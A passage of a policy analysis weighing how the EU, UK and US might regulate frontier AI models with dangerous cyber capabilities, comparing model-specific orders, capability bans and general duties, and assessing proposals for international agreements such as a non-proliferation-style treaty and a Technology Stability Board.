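The accord has less legal force, but it helps the case for similar duties in Europe. In September, the Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police", signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Meta refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice but has promised the White House an external auditor. Meta would therefore find it harder to argue that a similar duty in Europe was unworkable, although it could still object to the details and the fines.

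The British government has not introduced a frontier AI bill and relies on voluntary testing by AISI. In addition to Clement-Jones's amendment, the Labour MP Alex Sobel has planned an AI Security Bill, which the campaign group ControlAI supports. The bill would "effectively halt the development of superintelligent AI", according to the BBC as quoted by TechRadar. Bills from individual MPs seldom become law without government support, so neither effort yet shows that the UK Parliament would pass such a rule.

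### Rules for one model, one capability or every frontier model

The US order of 12 June named two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and took effect the same evening, faster than any general law could have. But it did not cover other models with similar skills, and by the autumn Anthropic had replaced both models with newer versions. The Record reports that the government later imposed separate restrictions on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and then withdrew them. An EU law that named Mythos would have the same problem of coverage, because legislators could not update it as fast as companies release new models. It would also be open to legal challenge, since EU law requires legislators to treat comparable cases alike, and Anthropic could ask why the law did not mention Astra.

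A rule about one capability lasts longer. The EU has just introduced such a rule, which bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, about a year after the Commission proposed the Omnibus that contains it. The Commission's guidelines were still a draft that day, with comments open until 8 January, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

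Such a ban would be harder to apply to hacking, because security teams write exploits every day, whereas almost nobody has a legitimate reason to make a fake nude image of a real person without consent. Banning models that can write exploits would take away defenders' tools, so a rule has to set conditions on testing, access and security instead. The rule would need a measurable trigger, and AISI's experience suggests that any test written into law would soon be too easy.

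General rules do not specify a test. Article 55 applied to Mythos and Astra without amendment, although legislators did not know of either model when they wrote it. However, such rules are vague, so two companies can reach opposite decisions about the same model.

The better choice is a general duty in the law, with cyber-specific triggers in an annex that the Commission could update through delegated acts. For example, legislators would decide once that developers of the most dangerous models need audits, and the Commission would revise the tests that identify those models. The Commission could then apply the rule to a particular model by individual decision, as it does now with designation. The developer could challenge that decision in court, a protection that European users of Mythos did not have in June.

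### International proposals

An EU law cannot stop someone from using a model outside Europe to attack European networks, so several politicians want an international agreement as well. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced on 16 September that she would invite the main frontier laboratories to discuss how to "pace the frontier", according to Reuters' *EU president backs AI slowdown, to invite frontier labs for talks* (2026). She also promised to work with Canada, the UK and others on evaluation, verification and AI security.

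The talks could start without new legislation, but a joint slowdown might be illegal. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the EU's main ban on cartels, covers agreements that limit "technical development". It allows exceptions for agreements that bring wider benefits, but companies would want assurance before relying on one. Amodei has asked for an antitrust waiver for coordination on safety, which suggests Anthropic sees a similar risk in the United States. A voluntary promise would also be easy to abandon, and the German Green MEP Alexandra Geese said in the October debate that technology "cannot be governed by a blog post".

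In November, Parliament passed a resolution backing an international agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. The vote was 405 to 133, with 60 abstentions, according to The Brussels Times. The resolution mainly concerns AI in elections, public administration and the EU's own institutions, so the size of the majority is limited evidence of support for frontier AI rules. It does not bind the Commission or the member states. In the October debate, Lagodinsky had gone further, calling for a "strategic AI restraint treaty" with binding rules that included the United States and China. He would build it on the Hiroshima AI Process, a set of voluntary commitments that the G7 countries began in 2023.

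A treaty enforced by inspections could cover new training runs reasonably well, but it would do little about models that already exist. Nuclear inspections work partly because inspectors can count and weigh enriched uranium, whereas a person can copy model weights in minutes and hide them on ordinary storage devices. Inspectors could more easily watch the large data centres that companies need to train frontier models, because the centres use enormous amounts of electricity and many specialised chips.

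Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board, and the open letter asks EU leaders to support it. The name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators and makes recommendations it cannot enforce. A similar body for AI could agree on common cyber tests and share warnings about new capabilities. It would be easier to create than a treaty organisation, and countries could join without accepting inspections. Some of this cooperation can begin sooner, because the AI Office has committed to take part in an evaluation network that AISI coordinates.

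Any agreement that leaves out the United States would miss most of the leading developers. According to a Financial Times report summarised by Uuk, the Commission sees a better chance of US participation since the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November midterm elections, partly because of concerns about AI and data centres. Von der Leyen said that working with Congress offered an opening but would take time. Congress can pass domestic safety rules that match European ones if it can overcome a presidential veto, but only the president can negotiate a treaty, and Trump has shown little interest in one that would slow American companies down.
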